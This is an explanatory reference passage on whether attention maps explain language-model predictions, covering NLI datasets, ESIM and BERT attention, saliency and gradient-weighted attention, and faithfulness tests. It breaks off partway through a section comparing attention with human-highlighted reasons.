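# Attention as an explanation of language models: natural language inference, and linguistic patterns in heads and layers

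## What are attention weights, and why were they read as explanations?

Attention weights are numbers that a neural network computes while it processes text. Each weight sets how much one position in the text (roughly, one word) contributes when the network builds a new representation of another position. The weights from one position are never negative and sum to one, so researchers can draw them as a heat map of words against words, called an attention map, and see where most of the weight falls. Since 2014 researchers have used these maps to explain individual decisions of language models and to look for grammar and other linguistic structure in what the models have learned. They have disagreed since 2019 about whether the maps are suitable for this.

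### Natural language inference

Much of the work on explaining decisions concerns one task, natural language inference (NLI). A model receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither, which is labeled neutral. *Interpreting Recurrent and Attention-Based Neural Models* (Ghaeini, Fern and Tadepalli, 2018) pairs the premise "A kid is playing in the garden" with three hypotheses. The premise contradicts "A kid is taking a nap in the garden" and entails "A kid is having fun in the garden." The third hypothesis, "A kid is having fun in the garden with her family," is neutral because the premise doesn't say who else is there.

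The entailment here is looser than strict logic, since a child can play without enjoying it. Because of how the datasets were made, NLI labels record what an ordinary reader would infer. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) introduced the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), which holds 570,152 sentence pairs and was about a hundred times larger than comparable resources. Some 2,500 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, saw a photograph's caption but not the photograph. Using the caption and what they knew about the world, they wrote one new caption that was definitely true of the scene, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. For "Two dogs are running through a field", the instructions gave the examples "There are animals outdoors", "Some puppies are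 running to catch a stick" and "The pets are sitting on a couch".

The photographs also eased the long-standing difficulty of deciding whether two sentences describe the same event. In an example from Bowman and colleagues, one sentence describes a boat sinking in the Pacific and the other describes a boat sinking in the Atlantic. The two contradict each other only if they describe the same event, which a worker can usually assume when both sentences describe one photograph.

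Bowman and colleagues collected four more judgements for about a tenth of the pairs. At least three of the five labels agreed for 98% of these pairs, but all five agreed for only 58%, and agreement was weakest on neutral. The "correct" label is therefore the one most annotators chose, sometimes by a narrow majority. A later corpus, Multi-Genre NLI (MNLI), repeats the procedure with premises from nine other sources of written and spoken American English. *Lost in Inference* (2024) revisits both datasets as tests for large language models.

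### Word vectors and LSTMs

A neural network represents each word as a vector, a list of perhaps a few hundred numbers. Training on text gives similar vectors to words that occur in similar contexts, such as "kid" and "child". The dot product, a common measure of similarity, multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. Rocktäschel, Grefenstette and colleagues (2015), in *Reasoning about Entailment with Neural Attention*, used ready-made vectors from a method called word2vec and kept them fixed while training their inference model. A word missing from the training sentences would then still have a vector close to those of similar words that appeared in them.

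A list of word vectors carries no information about how the words combine. Recurrent networks supply it by reading one word at a time and carrying a state forward. The long short-term memory network (LSTM), the recurrent network in the inference models of this period, carries a memory vector c and an output vector h. At word number t it computes

cₜ = fₜ ⊙ cₜ₋₁ + iₜ ⊙ gₜ

hₜ = oₜ ⊙ tanh(cₜ)

where ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry. The vector gₜ is new content, which the network derives from the current word and the previous output. The other three vectors, f, i and o, are gates: lists of numbers between 0 and 1, again derived from the current word and the previous output. Where the forget gate f is close to 1, the old memory survives; where the input gate i is close to 0, the new word leaves no trace; the output gate o controls how much of the memory shows in h. A bidirectional LSTM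 adds a second reader that runs from the last word to the first, and joins the two outputs, so that the vector for each word reflects the words on both sides of it.

An LSTM's weak point is that its single state at the end of a sentence has to hold everything that came before. Bowman and colleagues trained an LSTM that encoded the premise and hypothesis as separate vectors and then compared them. It reached 77.6% accuracy on SNLI, slightly below the 78.2% of a classifier that used hand-designed features such as word overlap.

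### Attention as a weighted average

Machine translation had the same bottleneck. Early neural systems squeezed the whole source sentence into one vector before producing the first word of the translation, and quality dropped sharply on long sentences. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, kept a separate vector hⱼ for every source word instead. For each word i of the translation, their network gives every source position j a score eᵢⱼ for how well the two match. It turns the scores into weights with a function called the softmax, and then takes the weighted average of the source vectors:

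αᵢⱼ = exp(eᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(eᵢₖ)

rᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ hⱼ

Suppose three source words have scores of 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials of these scores are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each by the total gives attention weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the three source vectors were (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), their weighted average would be (0.76, 0.33), which is closest to the first vector.

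Scores of 12, 11 and 10 would give the same weights, because only the differences between scores count. A weight of 0.67 therefore means that a word matched better than the other words, but it may still have matched badly. The weights must sum to one even when nothing in the sentence is relevant. In many later models, the surplus weight then collects on an attention sink, which is a token with little content, often the first.

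Bahdanau and colleagues gave their network no information about which English words correspond to which French ones. A small neural network computes the scores, and it was trained with the rest of the system on whole sentences and their translations. This improved the reputation of attention maps considerably, because the system had learned any sensible pattern in them without being given the word matches.

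### From word alignment to entailment

Attention greatly improved English-to-French translation. With training sentences of up to 50 words, it raised the score on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, from 17.82 to 26.75. The heat maps attracted as much interest. Most of the weight ran along the diagonal, linking first word to first word and second to second, except where the two languages differ. For "European Economic Area", translated as "zone économique européenne", the weight fell first on "Area", then on "Economic", then on "European". For "the man", translated as "l'homme", the weights for "l'" fell on both English words, which makes sense because the choice between "le", "la", "les" and "l'" depends on the noun.

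Bahdanau and colleagues interpreted αᵢⱼ as the probability that target word i is a translation of source word j. They also wrote that it reflects the importance of position j in deciding the network's next state and next word, which made the attention weight an explanation of the network's output. This seemed harmless in translation, because a bilingual reader can check word alignments. But the vector at "Area" came from a bidirectional network and contained information about the whole sentence, so weight on that position was not weight on that word alone. In *The elephant in the interpretability room*, Bastings and Filippova (2020) cite later work by Ding and colleagues, who recovered better word alignments with saliency methods than with attention. Saliency methods compute how strongly the output depends on each input word.

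Rocktäschel and colleagues applied attention to entailment. In their model, one LSTM reads the premise, and a second LSTM starts from the first one's final memory and reads the hypothesis. At each word of the hypothesis, the model computes attention weights over all the words of the premise. Attention from the words of one sentence to the words of another is called cross-attention. On SNLI, the two LSTMs reached 80.9% accuracy without attention, 82.3% with attention computed once at the end of the hypothesis, and 83.5% with attention at every word, which was a record at the time. ESIM, the 2017 model that Ghaeini and colleagues analysed, also combines LSTMs with cross-attention.

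The heat maps again looked like reasoning. "Trashcan" in one sentence lined up with "garbage can" in the other, "kids" with "boy" and "girl", and "snow" with "outside", a match that requires some knowledge of the world. When the two sentences were unrelated, the weight shifted to function words such as articles. Rocktäschel and colleagues picked these examples by hand from ten randomly drawn samples for each model, so the maps show that these patterns can occur but not how often.

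They also added a warning, and the reason for it is visible in their equations. The vector from which the model reads off its label is

h* = tanh(Wᵖ r + Wˣ h)

where r is the result of the attention steps, h is the last output of the LSTM that read the hypothesis, and the two W's are learned matrices. That LSTM began with the memory of the premise, so h alone contains information about both sentences. The model could in principle draw most of its answer from h and very little from r, and the heat map would look no different. Interpretations based on attention weights, they wrote, "have to be taken with care".

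### Transformers, BERT and GPT-2

These systems added attention to a recurrent network. In *Attention Is All You Need*, Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) removed the recurrent network. Their architecture, the transformer, uses self-attention, which relates the words of a text to one another. More precisely, it relates tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

From the current vector of each token the network computes three new vectors, a query, a key and a value, by multiplying it with three learned matrices. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key gives the score for that pair. The softmax turns the scores into weights, and the weights then average the values. For all tokens at once, with queries, keys and values stacked into the matrices Q, K and V, the output is

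softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V

where dₖ is the length of a key. Without the division, longer vectors would produce larger scores. If the entries of a query and a key vary independently with variance 1 and there are 64 of them, their dot product has a variance of 64 and typically lands around 8 or −8. Differences of that size push nearly all the weight onto one token, and training slows down because small changes in the scores no longer have much effect. Dividing by √64 = 8 brings the scores back into a workable range. The separation of keys from values matters for interpretation too, since whatever makes a token attract weight need not be the content that it passes on.

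A transformer runs several of these computations in parallel, called heads, each with its own query, key and value matrices. Each head produces only one average per token, so having several lets the network draw on different tokens for different purposes. The network then joins their results and mixes them with one more matrix. This attention step is followed by a feed-forward network, which transforms the vector at each position separately. Together they form a layer, and a transformer is a stack of such layers.

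A residual connection around each of the two steps adds the step's input to its output. Attention therefore modifies a token's vector rather than replacing it. A layer's attention map shows neither the residual path nor the feed-forward network. A map from the eighth layer also doesn't simply show weights between words, because seven layers have already mixed information across positions. Vaswani and colleagues nonetheless saw interpretability as a side benefit of their design. After looking at example maps, they wrote that individual heads clearly learn different tasks and that many "appear to exhibit behavior related to the syntactic and semantic structure" of sentences. The search for grammar in heads starts from remarks like these.

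Two transformers became the standard models for that search. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) trained one of them, BERT, at Google. The training procedure selects 15% of the tokens at random, hides most of them, and has the model predict the originals from the rest of the text. Because a missing word may depend on what comes after it, every token in BERT can attend to tokens on both sides. BERT also has two tokens that correspond to no word. [CLS] opens every input, and its final vector serves as a summary from which a classifier can predict a label. [SEP] marks the end of a sentence or passage. For NLI, the premise and the hypothesis go into one input with [SEP] between them, so self-attention over the joined text includes cross-attention in both directions. After further training on MNLI, the smaller version of BERT labelled about 84% of the test pairs correctly.

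GPT-2, which OpenAI announced in *Better language models and their implications* (2019), learned to predict the next word from all the previous ones. Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, because the network sets the scores of later tokens to minus infinity and the softmax then gives them a weight of zero. In "the bank of the river", GPT-2 cannot use "river" when it computes the vector for "bank", but BERT can. As a result, the attention map is a triangle for GPT-2 and a full square for BERT.

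The smaller version of BERT and the smallest GPT-2 both have 12 layers of 12 heads, or 144 heads each. For a text of 20 tokens, this BERT produces 144 attention maps containing 57,600 weights in total, and anyone who browses that many maps is likely to find one that looks meaningful. Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, write layer and head with a hyphen, so 8-10 is head 10 of layer 8. Vig and Belinkov (2019), in *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model*, count GPT-2's layers and heads from zero, so their layer 4 is the fifth from the bottom.

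### Faithfulness, plausibility and two questions

Attention weights are appealing as explanations because the model already computes them and there is one for every token. *Is Attention Explanation?* (Bibal, Cardon and colleagues, 2022) describes how attention came to look like a way to raise performance while also providing some explanation. Clark and colleagues call attention "naturally interpretable" because a weight has a clear meaning: how much a particular word counts in computing the next representation of the current word. That is correct for a single step inside a single head. Concluding that the word mattered for the model's answer is a much larger claim, because many other steps lie between that step and the answer.

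*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the model's output. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People would make better decisions with this system because they would trust the sensible-looking highlights and distrust the others, even though none of the highlights would be related to how the model reached its answer. In their other example, a judge receives a forecast of whether a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing but unfaithful explanation, and the defendant is worse off the more convincing the explanation is.

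Human approval therefore cannot establish faithfulness. If people could tell by looking whether an explanation matched the model's workings, they would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. The early heat maps therefore prove rather little about faithfulness. Bahdanau and colleagues reported that their alignments "agree well with our intuition", and the maps of Rocktäschel and colleagues impress because a person would have matched the same words, but both observations concern plausibility. Establishing faithfulness requires testing the model, for instance by deleting the words with the most weight and checking whether the prediction changes.

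Jacovi and Goldberg note that every heat map of this sort also assumes that the parts of the input contribute independently of one another. This is plainly false for "not good", where "not" changes what "good" contributes. But they also advise against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. Any explanation simplifies, so there will always be an input on which it fails, and it is more useful to ask how faithful a method is for a particular model, task or kind of input.

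People have also read attention maps for two different purposes, to explain why a model gave a particular answer to an input and to find out what linguistic structure a model has learned. *Explainability for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2023) draws a similar distinction between local explanation, which concerns the prediction for a specific input, and global explanation, which concerns how a model works overall. The two purposes require different evidence. Explaining why a model labels the playing child and the napping child a contradiction means identifying what in that pair of sentences produced the label. To learn whether some head in BERT connects verbs with their direct objects, a researcher doesn't need to explain any prediction, but instead runs the head over thousands of sentences whose grammar linguists have annotated and counts how often it picks out the right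 word.

Some of the disagreement over attention comes from confusing different meanings of "explanation". Bastings and Filippova argue against using attention to show a developer which input words mattered most for a prediction, but in the same paper they call the study of what attention does inside a model "a perfectly justified research goal". Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, object that any claim that attention explains nothing depends on how one defines explanation. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) still found no definitive theoretical support for either side.

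Showing that attention weights match grammatical relations does not show that they explain a model's predictions, or vice versa. A head might connect almost every verb with its object while nothing later in the network depends on the result. A model might also classify two sentences as contradictory because of a link between "playing" and "nap", which is not a grammatical relation.

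## Does an attention map show why an inference model chose its answer?

The heat maps of Rocktäschel and colleagues show which words an inference model matched, but those matches may not fully explain its answer. Ghaeini and colleagues found cases in which ESIM, the Enhanced Sequential Inference Model, changed its answer while its attention map stayed nearly the same. They chose ESIM because many of the most accurate NLI models of the time were variants of it.

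### How ESIM compares two sentences

Chen, Ling and colleagues (2016), in *Enhanced LSTM for Natural Language Inference*, built ESIM from two rounds of reading with a round of cross-attention between them. A bidirectional LSTM first reads the premise and the hypothesis separately. It produces a vector uᵢ for each premise word and a vector vⱼ for each hypothesis word. The model then takes the dot product of every premise vector with every hypothesis vector:

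eᵢⱼ = uᵢ · vⱼ

It uses each of these similarity scores twice. A softmax over the hypothesis words gives the weights α with which a premise word draws on the hypothesis, and a softmax over the premise words gives the weights β with which a hypothesis word draws on the premise:

αᵢⱼ = exp(eᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(eᵢₖ),  ũᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ vⱼ

βᵢⱼ = exp(eᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(eₖⱼ),  ṽⱼ = Σᵢ βᵢⱼ uᵢ

The vector ũᵢ is the attended vector of premise word i, which summarizes the parts of the hypothesis that resemble that word. The two weights for a pair of words, one in each direction, can differ greatly. In the hypothesis "A kid is having fun in the garden with her family", the word "her" has no counterpart in the premise, but its weights must still sum to one, so most of the weight may fall on the premise's "kid". In the other direction, the premise's "kid" matches the hypothesis's "kid" much better than it matches "her",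 so its weight on "her" can be close to zero.

Next, ESIM compares each word with its attended vector. It joins four vectors end to end and passes them through a small layer with learned parameters W and b:

aᵢ = [uᵢ; ũᵢ; uᵢ − ũᵢ; uᵢ ⊙ ũᵢ]

pᵢ = ReLU(W aᵢ + b)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Chen and colleagues included the difference and the entry-by-entry product hoping they would bring out relations such as contradiction. The same step turns the hypothesis words into vectors qⱼ. A second bidirectional LSTM reads the two sequences of comparison vectors. For each sentence, the model takes the average and the maximum of its outputs over all positions. A classifier with one hidden layer turns the four resulting vectors into probabilities for the three labels.

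ESIM reached 88.0% accuracy on SNLI. When Chen and colleagues removed one part at a time, accuracy fell to 87.2% without attention from premise to hypothesis, 86.5% without attention from hypothesis to premise, and 87.0% without the comparison by difference and product. Removing the comparison lowered accuracy about as much as removing one direction of attention. These figures are averages over the whole test set, so they don't show what attention contributed to any single answer.

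### One premise, three answers

Ghaeini and colleagues trained ESIM-50, a small version of ESIM with 50-dimensional vectors, and gave it the premise "A kid is playing in the garden" with the three hypotheses from the start of this reference. It correctly labeled the kid taking a nap as a contradiction, the kid having fun with her family as neutral, and the kid having fun as entailment. The attention maps for the three pairs looked much alike.

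This is unsurprising because the dot product is larger for similar vectors, and the natural matches are the same in every pair: "kid" with "kid", "garden" with "garden", and one verb phrase with the other. The model's prediction about whether a nap rules out playing depends on the comparison vectors and everything computed after them. ESIM also computes the scores of all three labels from one set of similarities, so a given pair of sentences has the same map whichever label a researcher wants to explain.

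To bring the decision into the picture, Ghaeini and colleagues computed the saliency of attention. Let y be the label that the model chose and S(y) its score. The attention saliency of a pair of words is

|∂S(y) / ∂eᵢⱼ|

This is the rate at which the chosen label's score changes as the similarity of the two words changes, with their vectors held fixed. Earlier work in language processing had computed such gradients for the input words, and Ghaeini and colleagues computed them for the similarity, an intermediate quantity in the network.

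The saliency maps for the three hypotheses differed clearly. For the contradiction, saliency was largest where "is playing" aligned with "taking a nap" and where the two mentions of the garden aligned. For the neutral pair, the alignment of "kid" with "her family" stood out. For the entailment, the alignment of "is having fun" with "kid is playing" stood out.

### Why the two maps can differ

The chain rule shows what the saliency map adds. Raising eᵢⱼ raises the weight αᵢⱼ and lowers the other weights in the same row. For any word k in the row, the derivative of αᵢₖ with respect to eᵢⱼ is αᵢₖ(1 − αᵢⱼ) if k is j, and −αᵢₖαᵢⱼ otherwise. Multiplying each of these by its vector vₖ and adding them up gives

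∂ũᵢ / ∂eᵢⱼ = αᵢⱼ (vⱼ − ũᵢ)

The attended vector moves towards vⱼ, and it moves further if word j already has a large weight and if vⱼ differs from the present average. How much this matters for the answer depends on the rest of the network. Write dᵢ for the gradient of S(y) with respect to ũᵢ, and d′ⱼ for the gradient with respect to ṽⱼ. Since eᵢⱼ also feeds the attention in the other direction, the full derivative has a matching term for it:

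∂S(y) / ∂eᵢⱼ = αᵢⱼ dᵢ · (vⱼ − ũᵢ) + βᵢⱼ d′ⱼ · (uᵢ − ṽⱼ)

An attention map contains only α, β or the similarities they are computed from. The gradients dᵢ and d′ⱼ sum up what the comparison layer, the second LSTM and the classifier do with the attended vectors, and they change with the label.

The table shows the α term of the derivative for three different gradients dᵢ, using the three-word example from the previous section. The weights and the vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) stay fixed, so their weighted average is always (0.76, 0.33).

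| | First word | Second word | Third word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Derivative if dᵢ = (1, 0) | 0.163 | −0.185 | 0.022 |
| Derivative if dᵢ = (0, 1) | −0.223 | 0.163 | 0.060 |
| Derivative if dᵢ = (1, 1) | −0.060 | −0.022 | 0.082 |

Saliency is the absolute value of these numbers. The same attention weights give three different saliency rankings, depending on the gradient. The second word ranks highest with the gradient (1, 0), the first word with (0, 1), and the third word, which has the smallest attention weight, with (1, 1).

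Each row of derivatives adds up to zero, and this is true of the α term in general. One word can gain weight only if others lose it, so if more weight on some words would raise the label's score, more weight on others must lower it. The β term can strengthen the α term or cancel it. If the β term were −0.08 for the third word in the last row, the saliency of that pair would be close to zero, even though the answer depended on the pair through both directions.

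### John, Mary and the book from Amazon

Ghaeini and colleagues also compared two models on the same sentences. The hypothesis was "A man ordered a book", and the premise was either "John ordered a book from amazon" or "Mary ordered a book from amazon". ESIM-50 labelled both pairs neutral. ESIM-300, a larger version with 300 dimensions, correctly labelled the John pair an entailment and the Mary pair a contradiction.

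The attention maps of the two models again looked similar. ESIM-300's similarities for "John" and "man" and for "Mary" and "man" were not noticeably different from ESIM-50's. The saliency maps did differ. ESIM-50 had its highest values at "ordered", while ESIM-300 had them at the pairs of each name with "man".

This name swap is the best evidence in the study, because the two premises differ only in the name. When "Mary" replaced "John", ESIM-300's answer changed from entailment to contradiction, so the name affected that answer. ESIM-50's answer stayed the same. The saliency maps reflect this difference between the models, but the attention maps don't. However, the swap can't confirm that ESIM-300 relied on the name's alignment with "man", because the name also enters the comparison vectors directly through uᵢ, and the BiLSTM spreads it into the vectors of neighbouring words.

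The garden hypotheses allow a similar check. Two of them differ only in "with her family", and the answer is entailment for one and neutral for the other. Those words therefore changed the answer, as the saliency map suggests. The study has no such check for the high saliency of the garden in the contradiction. The garden may matter because a nap rules out playing only if both sentences describe the same scene, but the study doesn't test this explanation.

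### Saliency of the LSTM gates

ESIM selects information through the gates of its LSTMs as well as through attention. Chen and colleagues had already plotted the input gate values for one pair of sentences and concluded from low values that "sitting" and "down" were not important to the decision. That reading has the same weakness as one based on an attention map, because a gate can have a high value for content that does not affect the classifier's output.

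Ghaeini and colleagues therefore plotted two curves over the words of each hypothesis in the garden example. One shows the size of the gate vector at each word, and the other shows the size of the gradient of S(y) with respect to that vector. They plotted both curves for the input, forget and output gates of the two LSTMs in ESIM-50. The input LSTM processes the words, and the inference LSTM processes the comparison vectors after the attention step.

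Saliency was spread over much of the sentence in the input LSTM but concentrated in the inference LSTM. For the contradiction, the input LSTM had high values at "taking" and "in", while the inference LSTM peaked at "nap". For the neutral pair, the values rose steeply at the end, over "with her family". This difference between the LSTMs fits the design, since only the inference LSTM works with vectors that already contain a comparison of the two sentences.

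The peak at "in" is easy to misread. In "A kid is taking a nap in the garden", "in" comes directly after "nap". The forget gate at "in" controls whether the LSTM keeps its memory of "nap", so a high value there may have little to do with the preposition. The backward LSTM's peaks were sometimes at other words.

Ghaeini and colleagues noticed that the saliency curves of the different gates agreed, and took this as a reason to interpret them together. Some of the agreement follows from the LSTM equations. Since cₜ = fₜ ⊙ cₜ₋₁ + iₜ ⊙ gₜ, the gradient for the input gate is ∂S/∂cₜ ⊙ gₜ and the gradient for the forget gate is ∂S/∂cₜ ⊙ cₜ₋₁. Both contain ∂S/∂cₜ, the gradient for the memory at that word, so both curves tend to rise when the answer is sensitive to that memory. Their agreement is therefore weak confirmation that the word matters.

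### How far the evidence goes

This evidence comes from only ten sentence pairs, with three garden pairs and two Amazon pairs in the main text and five more in an appendix. Ghaeini and colleagues did not count how often the most salient alignment is decisive, or compare their maps with human judgements such as the words marked in the e-SNLI dataset. Readers accept the saliency maps largely because they would have picked the same words themselves, which is a judgement of plausibility.

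In the appendix's examples, ESIM-50 correctly judged that "two men with shirts and four men without" entails a sentence about six men, and that a man who ordered a book "30 hours ago" ordered it "yesterday". A reader could conclude too readily from saliency maps for such pairs that the model adds two and four or converts hours into days. Testing this would require changing the numbers and checking whether the model's labels are still correct. With "300 hours ago", for example, a model that understood the phrase should no longer answer entailment.

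Gradients also measure only the effect of small changes. Suppose a premise word divides its attention between two hypothesis words, with weight α on the first. The derivative then contains the factor α(1 − α), which is 0.25 for an even split but only about 0.01 for a weight of 0.99. If the score differs by 5 points depending on which word gets all the weight, the derivative at 0.99 is about 0.05, but moving all the weight to the second word would shift the score by nearly 5. A saliency map can therefore leave a confident match such as "garden" with "garden" almost blank even when the answer depends on it. Bastings and Filippova describe the same problem, called saturation, for gradients at the input words.

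They also distinguish sensitivity, which is how much the output would change if a quantity changed, from the contribution the quantity makes at its actual value. A plain gradient measures sensitivity. Multiplying the gradient by the value measures the contribution, and they call only this second measure "saliency". The choice of formula can change the explanation. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison of six explanation methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They argue that every method of this kind depends on assumptions that its users should state. Another reasonable formula might have highlighted other words in the garden example.

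Taking the absolute value also discards the sign, so a bright cell in the saliency map can mean that the alignment supports the label or that it counts against it. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, tested how often explanations get the sign wrong. They removed or masked the input with the largest explanation weight and checked whether the model's confidence moved in the direction that the weight implied. Their nine datasets included SNLI. Across the experiments, raw attention was among the worst methods, as one would expect of weights that are never negative, and attention multiplied by its gradient did much better. *Transformer Interpretability from Perspective of Attention and Gradient* (2026) offers a version that deliberately uses absolute gradients to remove the classifier's influence and isolate the behaviour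 of attention, but explaining why a model answered "contradiction" requires keeping that influence.

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) reported the kind of count that the ESIM study lacks, though for models that classify topics and rate reviews. They ranked the inputs to a model's last attention layer in several ways, then set the attention weights to zero from the top of each ranking until the model's decision changed. The better the ranking, the fewer removals this should take. In 10 of the 16 models that read words in context, ranking by gradient took fewer removals than ranking by attention weight for more than half of the test texts. Ranking by the product of the gradient and the weight often took slightly fewer still.

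The objections weaken Ghaeini and colleagues' claim to have pinpointed the critical alignments, but not the negative result. A few counterexamples are enough to show that nearly identical attention maps can accompany different answers. The derivative explains how, because it measures the effect of an alignment between two words on the decision, while an attention map displays only the alignment.

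### Gradient-weighted attention in transformers

Later methods usually take the gradient with respect to the attention weight instead of the similarity score. The two are closely related. In ESIM the gradient with respect to αᵢⱼ is dᵢ · vⱼ if the other weights stay fixed, so the α term of the saliency formula equals

αᵢⱼ (∂S/∂αᵢⱼ − Σₖ αᵢₖ ∂S/∂αᵢₖ)

This is attention times gradient, after subtracting the row's weighted average from the gradient. The later methods drop the subtraction.

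*Grad-SAM* (Barkan, Hauon and colleagues, 2021) scores each token in BERT's input by multiplying every attention weight by its gradient, with negative gradients set to zero, and averaging the products over all heads and layers. A token scores high if it receives much attention and more attention to it would raise the label's score. Barkan and colleagues removed the negative gradients because many attention weights close to zero have them, and their total can outweigh the few positive values.

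Barkan and colleagues tested Grad-SAM by keeping only the highest-ranked tokens and masking the rest. On AG News, a dataset of news articles sorted by topic, BERT had an F1 score (a measure of classification accuracy) of 0.942 with the full text. With the best 20% of tokens, it scored 0.921 under Grad-SAM, 0.911 when the ranking used positive gradients alone, and 0.855 when it used attention alone. On film reviews, with 30% of the tokens, the three figures were 0.949, 0.946 and 0.837. Most of Grad-SAM's advantage over attention alone therefore came from the gradient, and the attention weight added little, much as in Serrano and Smith's experiment. Grad-SAM did less well in the reverse test, which masked the highest-ranked tokens, so that a larger drop in accuracy meant a better ranking. On AG News, masking the top 20% of tokens lowered accuracy by 14.0 points under Grad-SAM and by 17.7 points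 when the ranking used plain attention from the [CLS] token.

Averaging over layers ignores the fact that a position in a high layer no longer stands for a single word. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, tried to trace relevance back through the layers. For each layer they compute a map Ā, the positive part of attention times gradient averaged over heads. They start with a table R in which every token is relevant only to itself, and update it layer by layer:

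R ← R + Ā R

At the end, the row for [CLS] gives the relevance of each input token to the label. Other rules cover cross-attention, for instance between question words and image regions.

The method became popular in fields as different as medical imaging and genomics. Cui and Fan (2026), in *Unraveling the Real Working Mechanism and Inherent Flaws of GAE*, dispute that it works as intended. For two layers, the update gives I + Ā₁ + Ā₂ + Ā₂Ā₁, where I is the starting table. Only the product Ā₂Ā₁ follows information through both layers. Cui and Fan point out that once a gradient has turned weights into contributions to the output, multiplying them makes no sense. For example, if the output were a length in metres, the formula would add square metres to metres.

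The products are also tiny in practice. Over 5,000 photographs, the average entry of Ā in an image transformer was about 0.00002, and adding up the maps of all layers gave nearly the same results in removal tests. Cui and Fan then built a toy model with three attention layers. When they made its inputs 10,000 times larger without changing the attention maps, the products dominated the explanation. If Cui and Fan are right, the method's good results come from the simple sum over layers, and the problem of words mixing across layers remains unsolved.

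Recent work uses gradient-weighted attention mostly for models that combine text and images. *Can Vision-Language Models Count?* (2025) favours it over unweighted attention because it keeps links that have high attention weights and also help the prediction. *DEX-AR* (2026) and *WISH* (2026) use attention times gradient as a baseline for newer methods to improve on. *DEX-AR* criticises the formula for neither filtering out irrelevant heads nor separating generated words that depend on the image from those that don't. *GRAF-VLA* (November 2026) extends the approach to models that turn images and instructions into robot movements.

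For inference models, the most telling test is older. Hao, Dong and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Attention Attribution*, worked with a BERT model trained on MNLI and addressed saturation directly. They scaled all the attention weights A of a layer from zero up to their actual values, computed the gradient at 20 points on the way, and multiplied the average gradient by the weight:

A ⊙ ∫₀¹ ∂F(tA)/∂A dt

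Here F is the model's output and t is the scaling factor. The average includes stages at which the output still responds to the weights, so an important link can score high even if the gradient at the end is close to zero. The drawback is that halfway along, the weights from each token sum to one half, which never happens in the trained model. Cui and Fan reject this use of averaged gradients because attention weights and the vectors they average come from the same features and cannot vary independently.

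In one contradiction from MNLI, a head gave much attention to the [SEP] token, but these links had low attribution scores. The links with the highest scores were between "don't" in one sentence and "I know" in the other. Hao and colleagues also collected the word patterns with the highest scores from 3,000 inputs and inserted them into other sentence pairs. In one case, the patterns that had contributed most to a contradiction were "floods" with "ice" and "Iowa" with "Florida". Inserting them elsewhere turned neutral and entailment predictions into contradictions. Adding the most damaging pattern, "with" and "math", to the hypothesis cut accuracy on entailment pairs from 82.87% to 0.8%.

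Here an explanation derived from one input predicted how the model would behave on others, which is much stronger evidence of faithfulness than a convincing heat map. But Hao and colleagues don't report a matching attack with words chosen by raw attention or at random, so it is unknown how much of the attack's effect comes from choosing words by attribution. They also scored the model against the original labels, although adding "with" and "math" to a hypothesis may make it assert something that the premise doesn't, as "with her family" did in the garden example. Neutral would then be the right answer.

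## Do attention maps pick out the words people give as reasons?

Ghaeini and colleagues judged their maps by eye, on ten sentence pairs. In the same year, Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (*e-SNLI*, 2018) had people mark the reasons for the labels in SNLI. Researchers could then count, over thousands of pairs, how often an attention map and a person pick the same words.

### What the annotators highlighted

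Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw the premise, the hypothesis and the correct label. They highlighted the words they considered essential for the label, then wrote a short explanation that used at least half of those words. For example, the premise "An adult dressed in black holds a stick" contradicts the hypothesis "An adult is walking away, empty-handed", and the explanation was that holding a stick involves the hands.

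For entailment pairs, workers had to highlight at least one word in the premise, and for contradiction pairs, at least one word in each sentence. For neutral pairs, they could highlight words only in the hypothesis. Camburu and colleagues also asked them to focus on what was not obvious and skip words that the hypothesis repeated from the premise.

These instructions make some disagreement with attention inevitable. Cross-attention tends to weight repeated words heavily, such as "garden" with "garden", and the annotators were told to skip such words. In the neutral garden pair, an annotator would have been allowed to highlight "with her family" but not the premise's "kid", although Ghaeini and colleagues' saliency map linked the two.

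The annotations also have gaps. Camburu and colleagues graded 1,000 of the written explanations and found an error rate of 9.6% overall but 19.6% for entailment, where workers often gave only one of several necessary reasons. The highlights for entailment probably have similar gaps, and an attention map loses points if it selects a relevant word that the worker left out.

### Attention against LIME, Anchors and a trained tagger

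In *Generating Token-Level Explanations for Natural Language Inference*, Thorne, Christodoulopoulos and colleagues (2019) trained an LSTM with cross-attention to about 81% accuracy on SNLI. They then selected every word whose attention weight passed a threshold and compared these words with the ones people had highlighted. Precision (P) is the share of selected words that people had highlighted, and recall (R) is the share of highlighted words that the method selected. The F1 score combines them as 2PR / (P + R), so it is high only if both are high.

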